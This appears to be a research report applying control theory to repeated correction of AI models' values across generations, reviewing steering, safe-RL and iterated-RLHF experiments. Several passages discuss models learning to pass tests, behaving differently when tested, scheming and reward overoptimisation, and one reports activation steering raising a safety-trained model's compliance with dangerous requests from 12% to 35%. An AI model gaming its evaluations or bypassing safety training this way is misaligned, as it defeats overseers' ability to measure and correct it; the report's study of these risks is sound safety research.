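Factories often make several products on one machine. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that keeping a separate estimate for each product was stable. Using one estimate for all products could make the process unstable when the process drifted and the products responded differently to the settings. They also report that a product's first runs after a long break can land far from the target. AI companies that train small and large models with the same methods would have reason to keep a separate estimate for each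 size.

### Differences between wafers and models

A factory can estimate W, V and the effect of a setting from a long history of runs, but a line of AI models provides far fewer data points. With eight independent, normally distributed values, an estimate of a variance is typically off by about half. Poor estimates matter less for noise than for the effect of a correction, because the penalty for misjudging q is mild. Underestimating the effect of a correction by more than a factor of two makes a planned gain of 1 unstable.

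Developers have some advantages over factories. They can give one model thousands of test questions, which reduces V without waiting for another generation. They can also try a correction on copies of a model before using it and measure how much its effect varies. This would give a first estimate of σ, although the correction may work differently on a larger successor.

Wafers also have a fixed target, such as a film thickness, whereas developers revise their description of how a model should behave. Each revision looks like a new error in every existing model. With a low gain chosen to filter out noise, such as 0.27, the error from a one-off revision of 10 points takes eight generations to shrink below 1 point. Since the developers know how large the revision is, they can apply it in full at once and use the low gain only for errors they learn about from tests.

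The measuring instruments also differ. Engineers can check a thickness gauge against a wafer of known thickness, but developers can't check their test against a model whose values are known to be exactly right. All the formulas here treat the test's errors as random, so they don't cover a test that consistently scores politeness as flattery, which would mislead developers at any gain.

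## Arguments about the target and its measurement

A test that scores politeness as flattery reads too high for every model, however many questions it has. Leaving out random noise, the measured error is e + s, where s is the measurement bias. Under proportional correction, the error stops changing when k × (e + s) equals b, so it settles at

b/k − s

Accumulated correction keeps adjusting until the measured error is zero, so the true error settles at

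−s

In the running example, training adds 2 points of flattery per generation and the gain is one half. Suppose the test reads 3 points too high. Proportional correction alone leaves the score at 4, so the models are actually 1 point too agreeable. Adding accumulated correction brings the score to zero but leaves the models 3 points too disagreeable, which is further from the target than with proportional correction alone.

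| Measurement bias s | Score, proportional only | True error, proportional only | Score, with accumulated correction | True error, with accumulated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

Accumulated correction is still better if the test misses some of the flattery, as in the top row. It does worse only when s has the same sign as the renewed bias and is larger than half of b/k, which is 2 points here.

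The final scores are the same in every row, so developers can't use them to find s. Even a developer who kept every score and correction could work out only b, because s cancels out of the change from one generation to the next. (If successors inherit only a share a of the error, s does affect the scores, but only as part of the sum b + (1 − a) × s.) Finding s requires a second instrument, such as people who read the conversations. If the two instruments' scores differ by 3 points, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. A mistake in the description of how models should behave has the same effect as a biased test, even if every instrument applies it perfectly.

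The measurement bias may also change in response to correction. Jeremy Gillen points out in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the easiest way to remove a fault is to train on examples of it, which may only teach the model to pass the test. Suppose training adds 2 points of error per generation, and a fifth of each correction improves only the test score. Once the score has settled, each correction lowers it by 2 points but lowers the true error by only 1.6. The true error then grows by 0.4 points per generation, or 10 points over 25 generations, while the score stays flat. Neither a higher gain nor accumulated correction slows this growth. Models that recognise tests make the measurement even less reliable, because they may behave differently in use.

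### The objection to Millidge

A commenter on Millidge's post argued that control theory addresses the wrong difficulty. Engineers use it when they know where they want a system to go and how far away it is, but can only move it through a limited actuator. With AI values, the commenter wrote, the set-point is vague and nobody can reliably measure the distance from it. If developers had a clear set-point and a reliable measurement, they could adjust the weights until the distance was zero, without control theory's tools.

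The last step is hasty, because adjusting weights until a measured distance reaches zero is itself a feedback loop, and the limits on gain and delay apply whenever the measurement is slow. But if a test were both perfect and fast, developers could correct each model until it passed, and little of the theory about generations would matter. The commenter is also right that feedback control can't repair a bad measurement, as the −s above shows.

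The best reply is that many controllers work with rough sensors and with actuators whose effects engineers know little about beyond their direction. Control theory supports this under certain conditions. *Analysis and Synthesis of Low-Gain Integral Controllers for Nonlinear Systems* (Simpson-Porco, 2020) considers systems that are too complex to model accurately but settle by themselves and respond to control. For a linear system with one input and one output, an engineer needs to know only whether a lasting increase in the input raises or lowers the output. Accumulated correction in the right direction then brings the error to zero, provided it is weak enough, because a slow correction lets the system settle between adjustments. Operators of power grids balance supply and demand this way, with a very low gain to avoid destabilising dynamics they can't predict exactly. *A biology-inspired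 approach to the positive integral control of positive systems* (2019) likewise finds that the sign of the response is what matters.

*Low-Gain Stability of Projected Integral Control for Input-Constrained Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Simpson-Porco, 2021) extends the result to systems that change in steps and to corrections with hard limits, a setting closer to a line of AI models. The system must again be stable without correction, so developers whose models inherit errors in full would first have to add proportional correction. That requires an estimate of how strong their corrections are, though a rough one is enough if the gain is low. With no delay, a system with a planned gain of 0.2 stays stable even if corrections are nine times as strong as intended.

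The reply covers errors in a test's scale but not in its zero point. If a test reads half or double the true error, accumulated correction still brings that error to zero, provided the loop stays stable. But the test has to read zero when the true error is zero. Suppose judges can reliably tell which of two models flatters more, but not whether either flatters too much. Their comparisons would show developers which way a correction had moved the model, but not when to stop correcting.

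Knowing which way each correction moves the trait it targets is also not enough to keep the loop stable when corrections have side effects. Suppose that training a model to flatter less by 1 point also makes it 1.2 points less cautious, and that training it to be more cautious by 1 point also makes it flatter 1.2 points more. If a model is 10 points too flattering and 10 points short on caution, and the gain is one half, the correction for flattery lowers flattery by 5 and caution by 6. The correction for caution raises caution by 5 and flattery by 6. The successor is 11 points off on both traits, even though each correction moved its own trait the right way, and the model after that is 12.1 points off. No positive gain, however small, makes this loop stable. Simpson-Porco gives the general condition for linear systems and a standard remedy, which is to choose the corrections jointly so that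 the side effects cancel. Developers would have to measure the side effects to do this.

Another commenter doubted that AI values change smoothly, since a small modification to a self-improving system might have large effects. The low-gain theorems do assume a smooth response. They don't require detailed knowledge of the dynamics, but they don't apply if the dynamics contain sudden jumps.

### Judging by inherited standards

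An AI system that judges its successor may share the faults it is supposed to find. If it detects only two fifths of the error, a gain of 0.5 acts like a gain of 0.2, and the error settles at 10 points instead of 4. The score settles at 4 in both cases, because the judge detects only 4 of the 10 points. Accumulated correction can still bring the error to zero, though more slowly, as long as the judge detects some of it. If the judge detects none of it, nothing is corrected, and the score stays at zero while the models become 2 points more flattering in every generation.

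Developers could compensate for a judge that detects only part of the error by raising the gain from 0.5 to 1.25, which would restore the original effect. But the loop would become unstable if they later switched to a judge that detects the whole error and their measurements were one generation old.

A judge may also use its own values as the standard. Suppose generation 0, which is 10 points too flattering, judges every later model by how far it departs from generation 0. Its own error then biases each measurement by −10, and accumulated correction holds the whole line of models at 10 points too flattering. If each model instead judges its immediate successor after the main training, it measures only what that training added. With a gain of one half, it removes 1 of the 2 new points, and the errors run 10, 11, 12, 13. A gain of 1 would remove both new points but leave the original error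 of 10.

Roger Dearnaley describes the extreme case in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*. He writes that an AI system can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because those goals "will always say 'No'". It needs another criterion, and he thinks it could use what its makers intended, or would have intended had they not made mistakes.

### Is there a basin of attraction?

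A basin of attraction is a region from which a system returns to the same resting point. In the model of inherited error with a stable gain, every starting error leads back to the same point, so the basin has no edge. The basin has an edge if correction works only while the error is small, for example because it relies on the AI system's cooperation. Christiano argued that a roughly corrigible system helps its overseer to correct it, which implies a basin with an edge. Max Harms made a similar claim in *0. CAST*, which proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. He expected almost-corrigible systems to help with their own correction because corrigibility, unlike nearly all other goals, doesn't give a system a reason to protect that goal from change.

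Wei Dai asks in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether this goes far enough, since overseers may be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, or reward moral certainty and avoid arguments against their beliefs. A corrigible AI system and such an overseer together form an agent with distorted values, and the pair will end up with the right values only if there is a basin of attraction around human values too. But if that basin is broad, an AI system that learned human values only approximately might also be safe, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

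One commenter replies that the basin may be very thin along some dimensions and thick along others. A system that used its best current standards to look for errors in its own reasoning might remove mistakes faster than it introduced new ones, if it started close enough. Dai doubts that humanity will be careful enough, and generously estimates that three people work full time on the relevant questions. Another commenter thinks that several resting points are likely. People's opinions shape the AI system, which shapes the society that forms their opinions, so a series of steps that each seem reasonable at the time could end somewhere that people today would rightly reject. A resting point only requires that nobody asks for further correction, which in the symbols used here means that measured error is zero, whatever s is.

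Dearnaley is more optimistic, and sets out three requirements for a basin. The AI system must stay willing to change its goals for as long as they are wrong. The changes must aim at what people want, which requires the system to care about that already. Repeated changes must also make net progress without taking the system out of the basin. He argues that a sufficiently capable system that starts close to alignment would work out that it should learn human values, because a made object gets its purpose from its makers. A system could follow that argument and still not care what its makers intended, and he accepts that such a system is outside the basin.

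Gillen disagrees about what the process can correct. He compares it to building a ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix, but the builders need a theory of storms to allow for weaknesses that only a storm would expose. For AI, the storm corresponds to a system that has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own goals. In the terms used above, the tests detect none of the remaining error, so the effective gain on it is zero however diligently developers correct everything else. Gillen considers this route to corrigible AI almost certain to fail.

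A commenter asked why the AI system couldn't report problems as it began to encounter them, between the lake and the storm. Gillen granted that it could, but he expects many such changes to be fast or hard to catch, even for the system itself. He bases his estimate on imagining designs that would pass every test and fail later, and he concedes that this method could exaggerate the risk. Harms has since accepted much of the criticism. He adds that a model that behaves almost corrigibly may need an almost entirely new design to become fully corrigible, so small corrections may not be enough.

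Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, defends a broader version called the "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems in this basin are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The post expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. It says the safety work needed to stay in the basin could be negligible or, in a bad case, ten times the effort spent on raising capabilities. It tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. However, it mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with AI systems behaving differently under test, which are among the hidden errors that worry Gillen.

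Gillen's argument is strongest for faults that no test can reveal, and Christiano's applies best to faults that an AI system can notice and has no motive to hide. Which kind dominates is an empirical question, and nobody in this dispute has measured a basin of attraction.

### What an edge does to the choice of gain

A stable loop can still fail if its error crosses an edge, beyond which correction no longer works, on the way to its resting value. Suppose that models help to evaluate their successors. A model with an error above 12 points is so agreeable that it approves anything, and one with an error below −5 is so contrary that it rejects all correction. The line of models starts with an error of 10 and a bias of 2 that is renewed in each generation. Measurement is exact and there is no delay.

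With a gain of 0.1, the errors are 10, 11, 11.9 and 12.7. The third successor's error exceeds the limit of 12, so correction stops and the error then grows by 2 points per generation. To keep the error within the limit, the resting value b/k must be below 12, so the gain must be above 0.17.

With a gain of 1.8, the first successor lands at −6, past the other edge of the basin. If training still worked normally, the renewed bias would move the next model back to −4, but a model that resisted changes to its values might resist that push too. Staying inside that edge requires a gain of at most 1.7. The basin therefore narrows the usable range from 0–2 to roughly 0.17–1.7, and a gain near 1 is well inside that range.

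Delay lowers the upper limit on the gain but doesn't change the lower one. If the line has stood at 10 for some time and measurements are one generation old, the gain can't exceed about 0.92. With a delay of two generations, no stable proportional correction can hold the error below 3.2 points, so it would be impossible to stay in a basin whose upper edge was closer than that.

Measurement bias makes it harder to tell when a generation has crossed an edge. With the test that reads 3 points too high, no delay, a gain of one half and accumulated correction of strength 0.2, the true errors are 10, 2.9, −1.8, −4.4 and −5.4. The last of these, generation 4, is past the lower edge, but its score is only −2.4. Developers who don't know where the edges are would do better to avoid both very weak correction and large overshoot, and to leave more room on the side where they suspect the test is biased.

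### When the target moves

People can also change their minds for good reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences differ between generations, shift over a person's life and form partly through interaction with technology. Measuring preferences can change them too. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. The target a developer finds by surveying users may therefore depend on the questionnaire.

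An outdated target acts as a measurement bias. Suppose users come to want blunter advice, so that the right level of agreeableness falls by 5 points, but the evaluations still use the old standard. The measurement bias s is then −5, and accumulated correction keeps the models 5 points too agreeable for their users even though they score perfectly on the evaluations. If new training text carries the changed norm into each model, the loop removes it as it would a renewed bias, and stronger correction resists this legitimate change more effectively.

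Updating the target from users' current opinions avoids this but allows the opposite mistake. Suppose that people grow used to flattering models, and in each generation their preferences move a tenth of the way towards what the models do. With a gain of one half and a bias of 2, the error settles at 2/(0.5 + 0.1), or 3.3 points, instead of 4. The error is smaller, but people's preferences move by a third of a point per generation, without limit, and the models move with them.

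The size of the gap doesn't show which case applies, because the two cases differ in how people came to want what they want. Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as control over how AI systems influence preferences, so that changes remain coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to people on reflection. These conditions are much harder to score than flattery. An easier precaution is to keep the original target and score each model against both that and the current one. In the example, the distance from users' current preferences would stay at 3.3 points while the distance from the original target kept growing, and someone could then ask whether the users had good reasons to change their preferences.

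## Experiments with feedback controllers in training and inside models

Researchers have tested proportional, accumulated and derivative correction on learning systems and found several of the patterns that control theory predicts. A time step in these experiments is one layer of a neural network or one iteration of a training run, not a generation of models.

### Correction from layer to layer

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word, and passes an updated list to the next layer. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting these numbers while the model runs, so it needs no retraining. For example, to make a model less toxic, researchers can subtract its average activations on toxic text from its average activations on harmless text, and add the difference at each layer.

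Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, argue that several common steering methods are proportional controllers in which a time step is one layer. The error is the average difference between the desired activations and the actual ones, and the correction u is this difference multiplied by a gain k. For a single dimension, their equation for the error at layer j is

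e(j+1) = A × (e(j) − u(j)) + w

where A is the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks a difference and w is a disturbance. The disturbance arises because the same average correction goes to every prompt, although a layer transforms different prompts differently, and because layers don't respond in strict proportion to a change. If A and w stay constant, the error settles at

w / (1 − A × (1 − k))

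When A is 1, this is w/k, the counterpart of b/k in a line of models.

The comparison with feedback control fits some steering methods better than others. Mean-AcT can measure the difference at each layer after correcting the layers before it. ActAdd is closer to open-loop control because it takes all its measurements from the unsteered model, so its corrections don't depend on the effects of earlier ones. Even with Mean-AcT, researchers compute fixed corrections in advance from sample prompts.

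Nguyen and colleagues propose PID Steering, which adds two terms to proportional correction: an accumulated term, which sums the differences at earlier layers, and a derivative term. They tested it on a 150-layer model with random weights and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small trained model. At each layer they measured how much of the average error still pointed in its original direction. With proportional correction alone, this component fell and then levelled off above zero. Adding the accumulated term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

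The trained model probably overshot much less than the random one. In the plots from the conference version of the paper (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the vertical scale runs from −0.2 to 0.6 for the random model, but the labels for Qwen, the trained model, run from 0 to 0.01, which leaves little room for overshoot below zero. A reading of zero rules out error only in the original direction. According to the paper's theory, error can remain in other directions, because accumulated steering can cancel a disturbance only if some change to the layer's input would produce the opposite effect.

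#### Stability limits

Proportional steering is provably stable for gains between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M, where M is the largest factor by which any layer stretches an average difference. If M is 1, the range is 0 to 2, the same as for a line of models without delay. Real layers can stretch differences much more. For Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the strength of accumulated correction must stay below 0.23 at a gain of 1. This implies an M of about 4.3, so the guaranteed range for the gain is 0.77 to 1.23. These limits are conservative because they assume that every layer stretches differences as much as the worst one.

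The printed proof that accumulated steering is stable contains a sign error. The stated condition ensures stability for a single dimension when the layers are identical, but the proof doesn't establish stability when the layers differ.

The paper also proves that a derivative term never increases the first overshoot. The proof assumes, among other things, that the sum starts at the value that offsets the disturbance. In the running example, starting the sum there gives an overshoot of −3.26, which a derivative term of strength 0.2 reduces to −2.94. The same term slightly increased the overshoot when the sum started at zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to developers who begin with no estimate of the bias.

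#### Toxicity results

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the extra terms make models less toxic. They gave two models 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and averaged the results over ten runs. A classifier trained to recognise toxic text and two language models acting as judges rated the answers. They also reported scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to show whether steering damaged other abilities.

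| Model | Steering | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (Llama judge) | Toxic (QVQ judge) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.42% | 14.17% | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT, measured before steering | 1.12% | 5.20% | 5.80% | 51.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT, measured layer by layer | 0.68% | 3.23% | 3.70% | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Layer by layer, all three terms | 0.51% | 2.90% | 3.40% | 51.3 |
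| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 15.00% | 15.81% | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT, measured before steering | 1.78% | 6.56% | 7.30% | 64.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT, measured layer by layer | 1.21% | 5.09% | 5.73% | 64.2 |
| Llama3-8B | Layer by layer, all three terms | 0.72% | 4.36% | 4.90% | 64.5 |

The paper claims that PID Steering reduces toxicity about eightfold. The classifier's ratings support this, but the judges' ratings show a 3.2- to 4.6-fold reduction. Proportional correction accounts for most of the reduction. Adding the accumulated and derivative terms lowers every rating further, but for the classifier and the Llama judge, the reported ranges overlap with those of proportional steering. The difference is clear only in the QVQ judge's ratings.

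For both models and all three raters, measuring layer by layer improved Mean-AcT more than the two extra terms did. Responding to the effect of earlier corrections seems to have mattered more than the form of the controller.

Varying the settings produced patterns the theory would predict. In Gemma2-2B, toxicity dropped sharply as the strength of accumulated correction rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. Strong accumulated correction combined with a low gain made the results worse in some cases, and a small derivative term prevented this.

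Nguyen and colleagues also used the same controller to steer models to comply with dangerous requests. In most of these tests, the success rate was 1 to 6 percentage points higher with PID Steering than with proportional steering. The difference was larger in a version of Gemma2-9B with extra safety training, where the success rate rose from 12% to 35%.

### Safety penalties in reinforcement learning

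In safe reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated robot learns to earn rewards while keeping a cost, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. The usual method subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, and adjusts this weight after every training iteration:

λ(n+1) = λ(n) + h × (cost − limit)

The weight can't go below zero. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) pointed out that this rule responds only to accumulated error. In the paper's experiments, the cost often oscillated around the limit, and the penalty lagged it by a quarter of a cycle.

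This lag arises because the weight is a running total of the excess cost. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even after the cost has started to fall, so it peaks only when the cost gets back to the limit. The penalty is then at its strongest, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. The weight shrinks until the cost has risen to the limit again, and by then the penalty is too weak to stop the cost from rising further.

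The agent adds a second stage of accumulation, because each iteration makes a small change to its existing behaviour. In the model of inherited error, two such stages with no proportional term produce swings that never shrink. Real training has some natural damping. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, Stooke and colleagues show that the equations resemble those of a weight on a spring, with damping that depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. A proportional term adds damping in the directions that affect the cost.

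#### Tests in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots cross a floor with hazards. Each time step was one training iteration, which consisted of a batch of about 13,000 simulated moves followed by an update. In one task with a four-legged robot, they used an h of 0.01 and cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The cost oscillated under accumulated correction alone, and adding a proportional term with a strength of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits.

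In a harder task, a proportional strength of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the noise level when h was above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high when h was below 0.1. Developers could therefore misjudge h by a large factor and still get good results. For values of h below 0.1, the proportional term also lowered the total amount by which agents exceeded their limits in all four tasks the paper compares.

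With accumulated correction alone, raising h made the oscillations smaller and faster. This is compatible with the theory that a large h causes more overshoot, because the effect of h depends on the source of the error. Learning to earn rewards keeps pushing the cost up, much as a renewed bias does. In the model of inherited error with k = 0 and a small h, a bias b acting on a line that starts on target causes swings of about b/√h, with each cycle lasting about 2π/√h steps, so quadrupling h halves both the size and the length of the swings. At an h of 0.1 the oscillations in cost disappeared, but the penalty jumped between its extremes and the robots earned less reward.

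The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. Stooke and colleagues let it respond only to rising costs, so that it wouldn't hold back an improvement. To keep noise from dominating it, they smoothed the measurements and compared costs 15 iterations apart. They also stopped the sum of past errors from going below zero. Otherwise, a long period of safe behaviour could build up a negative total, a form of windup, and delay the penalty when the cost next rose.

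The right controller settings depend on the scale of the rewards. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 10, the controller behaved as though its gains were 10 times smaller. They corrected for this by comparing how strongly the reward and the cost affected the agent's updates. Training then followed nearly the same course even when the rewards differed by a factor of 100.

#### Later work on penalties

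Pure accumulated correction is still common. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes it as the standard way to set safety penalties when training language models with RLHF. Each update of the penalty is one time step. This method can be unstable in language model training too. *RedRFT* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for safety testing, reports that the penalty oscillates severely when its learning rate, the counterpart of h, is badly chosen.

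*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the accumulated sum with a fixed-weight penalty that applies only when the expected cost is above the threshold, somewhat like a heater that a thermostat switches on and off. This avoids windup, but someone has to choose a large enough weight.

In safe reinforcement learning outside language models, the proportional and derivative terms have proved useful but harder to set than the 2020 results suggested. *CSPO* (2026) notes that they add more settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) tested them with several constraints at once and found that only a narrow range of settings, such as an h of 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Each penalty changes the same agent, so correcting one cost can disturb another, as in the example of flattery and caution. A line of AI models has many values to correct at once, so it is closer to this case than to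 a robot with a single cost.

Another approach is to estimate the disturbance directly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) makes a single estimate of everything that pushes the cost away from its target, then subtracts it. Developers could similarly subtract an estimate of the renewed bias. The paper reports less oscillation than with the older methods, though only in simulation.

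### Controlling drift and randomness in language models

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a feedback rule to stop training from moving a model too far from its starting point. They measured the distance by KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the next word diverge, and penalised it with a weight β. After each batch of training, they adjusted the weight:

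β(n+1) = β(n) × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The error is the fraction by which the divergence exceeds its target, and the rule clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is 50% too high, for example, the error counts as 0.2 and the weight rises by 2%. At that rate, the weight doubles in 35 batches. The clipping prevents one unusual batch from changing the weight much, but it also slows the response to a large error.

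Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller because each change is proportional to the clipped error. In this report's terms, it is accumulated correction, because the weight stays the same when the error is zero and its logarithm adds up past changes. It can therefore hold the divergence at its target without a lasting error, but it can also overshoot.

Some recent methods use a constant KL weight instead of an adaptive one. The 2026 paper on RLHF with safety constraints, for instance, adapts its safety penalties but leaves the KL weight fixed. It is hard to tell how many companies still use the adaptive version, because they publish few such details.

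A newer controller, *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), regulates entropy, the randomness of a model's word choices. If entropy falls too low during reinforcement learning, the model stops trying new approaches, and if it rises too high, the output becomes noisy. Learning from successful answers lowers entropy, and learning from unsuccessful ones raises it. At each training step, the controller adjusts how much the model learns from each kind of answer, based on the current error in entropy and the sum of past errors.

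In Yang and colleagues' theory, proportional correction is enough to bring entropy to its target when a model trains on answers it has just written. When the model trains on answers from an earlier version of itself, proportional correction leaves a steady-state error that only the accumulated term removes. This matches the difference between a process with no lasting disturbance and one with a constant bias. They report that the method kept entropy at the desired level in training runs with more than a million prompts.

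### How good the measurements were

For all these controllers, researchers could compute the error as a number at every step, an advantage that developers correcting values from one generation to the next don't have. Entropy comes directly from the model's probabilities, and a simulator can count each contact with a hazard. The targets were equally clear, whether or not they were worth pursuing.

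The training experiments also allowed far more corrections. A full run in Safety Gym took about 40 million simulated moves, or roughly 3,000 iterations, so a controller could overshoot many times and still settle. A developer who calculated a derivative term the same way would have to compare models 15 generations apart.

Under these conditions, the experiments are good evidence that simple control laws can predict how large, nonlinear learning systems behave. The evidence is strongest for the general pattern of steady-state error and overshoot. The specific gains don't transfer, because they changed with the units, the task and the number of constraints.

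## Experiments that repeat correction over several generations

Other experiments more closely resemble a succession of AI models, because each step produces a new model that learns from its predecessor's output or from judgements of that output. They allow at most a few dozen corrections, and most use small models.

### Correcting the data that trains the next model

Models that generate images or text often get worse if they train repeatedly on their own output, a problem researchers call model collapse. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) tried correcting the output before the next model learned from it. Their first model trains only on real examples. Each later model starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on the same real examples, plus new ones that the predecessor generated and a correction function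 made more realistic.

In the theoretical version, the correction replaces part of the predecessor's output with output from the ideal model, meaning the best one that the architecture allows. With a correction strength of γ, the next generation learns from

(predecessor + γ × ideal) / (1 + γ)

A correction strength γ of 0 leaves the predecessor's output unchanged, a strength of 1 mixes it equally with the ideal output, and an infinite strength replaces it entirely. The correction removes a share γ/(1 + γ) of the difference from the ideal. This share is the gain k, which lies between 0 and 1. The correction can't overshoot, because a gain above 1 would need a negative amount of the predecessor's output in the mixture.

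Gillman and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between a model's weights and the ideal weights. Each generation multiplies the inherited part of this limit by ρ/(1 + γ) and adds a training error τ, so after many generations the limit approaches

τ / (1 − ρ/(1 + γ))

The factor ρ depends mainly on λ, the number of generated examples per real one. If the architecture can represent the real data exactly, ρ is λ/(1 − λ). With half as many generated examples as real ones, ρ equals 1 and the long-run limit is τ/k, which has the same form as b/k.

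| Correction strength γ | Equivalent gain k | Share of the error inherited | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | none |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% | 5τ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 2τ |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20% | 1.25τ |
| unlimited | 1 | 0% | τ |

Even unlimited correction strength leaves an error of up to τ. The correction makes the generated examples perfect, but the next round of training adds error because the real data are finite and the optimisation is imperfect. Similarly, a gain of 1 leaves an error of b in the model of inherited error. However, τ only limits the size of the new error, which may point in a different direction each time, so τ covers noise as well as constant bias. τ also rises very slowly with the number of generations, because the guarantee has to allow for bad luck in any of them.

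The theorem applies only if the first model is close enough to the ideal. Gillman and colleagues conjecture that correction widens the range of first models that qualify, but they don't prove it.

A toy experiment tested different correction strengths over successive generations. Each model was an estimate of the centre and spread of a two-dimensional bell curve. The first estimate used 50 real points, and each generation added 25 synthetic points, which is exactly the ratio at which the theorem gives no long-run limit without correction. Stronger correction led to smaller and steadier errors in later generations, and even very weak correction helped.

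#### Fifty generations of human movement

The main experiment used a model that turns a written description into a moving human skeleton. The feet in these generated movements can slide along the floor or sink through it. Gillman and colleagues had a simulated body imitate each movement as closely as the laws of physics allowed, then trained the next generation of the model on the imitations. They ran 50 generations, each with about a fifth as much training as the first model.

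With only 64 real movements and an equal number of generated ones, the uncorrected line collapsed. Its movements became less realistic and matched their descriptions no better over time, while the corrected line kept improving. With 2,794 real movements and a quarter as many generated ones, the uncorrected line deteriorated less, but its quality was still worse on average than the corrected line's and varied more between generations.

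In both cases, the corrected line ended up close to a control line trained only on real movements. The correction therefore prevented most of the harm from training on generated data, but the corrected models weren't clearly better than the controls.

The simulator's physics didn't come from the models, so it couldn't drift with them as a judge with inherited standards might. Gillman and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where such a corrector exists. Developers have no equivalent of a physics simulator for honesty or caution.

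### Old data as a weak correction

Keeping some real data in every generation also limits drift. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, study loops in which a fixed share α of each generation's training data comes from the original real dataset. Their limit on the error includes a term for drift, which after i generations is proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)^i) / α

This is the formula for inherited error under proportional correction, where α is the gain and the first model starts on target. If α is close to zero, the drift adds up with each generation, like an uncorrected bias. If a tenth of the data is real (α = 0.1), the total drift after ten generations is 6.5 times the drift from a single generation, and it never exceeds 10 times that amount.

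Generated data also helps in this theory, because each model learns better from a larger dataset. Fu and colleagues find that the best amount of generated data is larger when there is less real data, even though adding more increases the drift.

The counterpart for a line of AI models would be to include the same human-written examples of good behaviour in every generation's training. The examples would pull each model towards the values they express, including any mistaken ones.

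### Four rounds of simulated human feedback

The reward model, the part of RLHF that predicts people's preferences, is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. Training the main model towards higher scores changes its answers, and can lead it to produce ones that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and in this report's terms it means that correction increases the measurement bias.

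Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating RLHF reduces this problem. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between pairs of the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model on those preferences, and then trained the main model to score well on that reward model. The main model had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of people to supply the preferences for 1,000 instructions per round and to score the final quality. Wolf and colleagues ran most setups with eight random seeds and one with four.

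The same large model supplied the preferences and the final grades, so the preferences had no measurement bias by construction. The experiment therefore tests how well small reward models learn a target. It can't show what happens when human raters prefer flattery.

Repeating the process reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, real quality, as scored by the large model, fell below zero once the main model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, quality stayed positive even at high divergence for all three ways of choosing the preference data, as long as each round restarted from the original model. Keeping the preferences from every round worked best, with the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. Most setups improved little after the third round, and all setups still showed slight overoptimisation after the fourth.

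#### Restarting from the original model

Wolf and colleagues compared two main ways to start a round: restarting from the original model, which had learned only from example answers, and continuing from the model that the previous round had produced.

Restarting the model each round was the most reliable method. When each round continued from the last, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average quality stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Quality improved in every round when the model was restarted each time, with the same method of choosing preferences. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last models gave steady improvement but couldn't correct the most overoptimised runs.

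In the model of inherited error, restarting sets the inherited share a to zero for the main model. Its faults can then return only through the original model, the preferences or the reward model. But a restart also discards useful learning, which limits how much later rounds can add.

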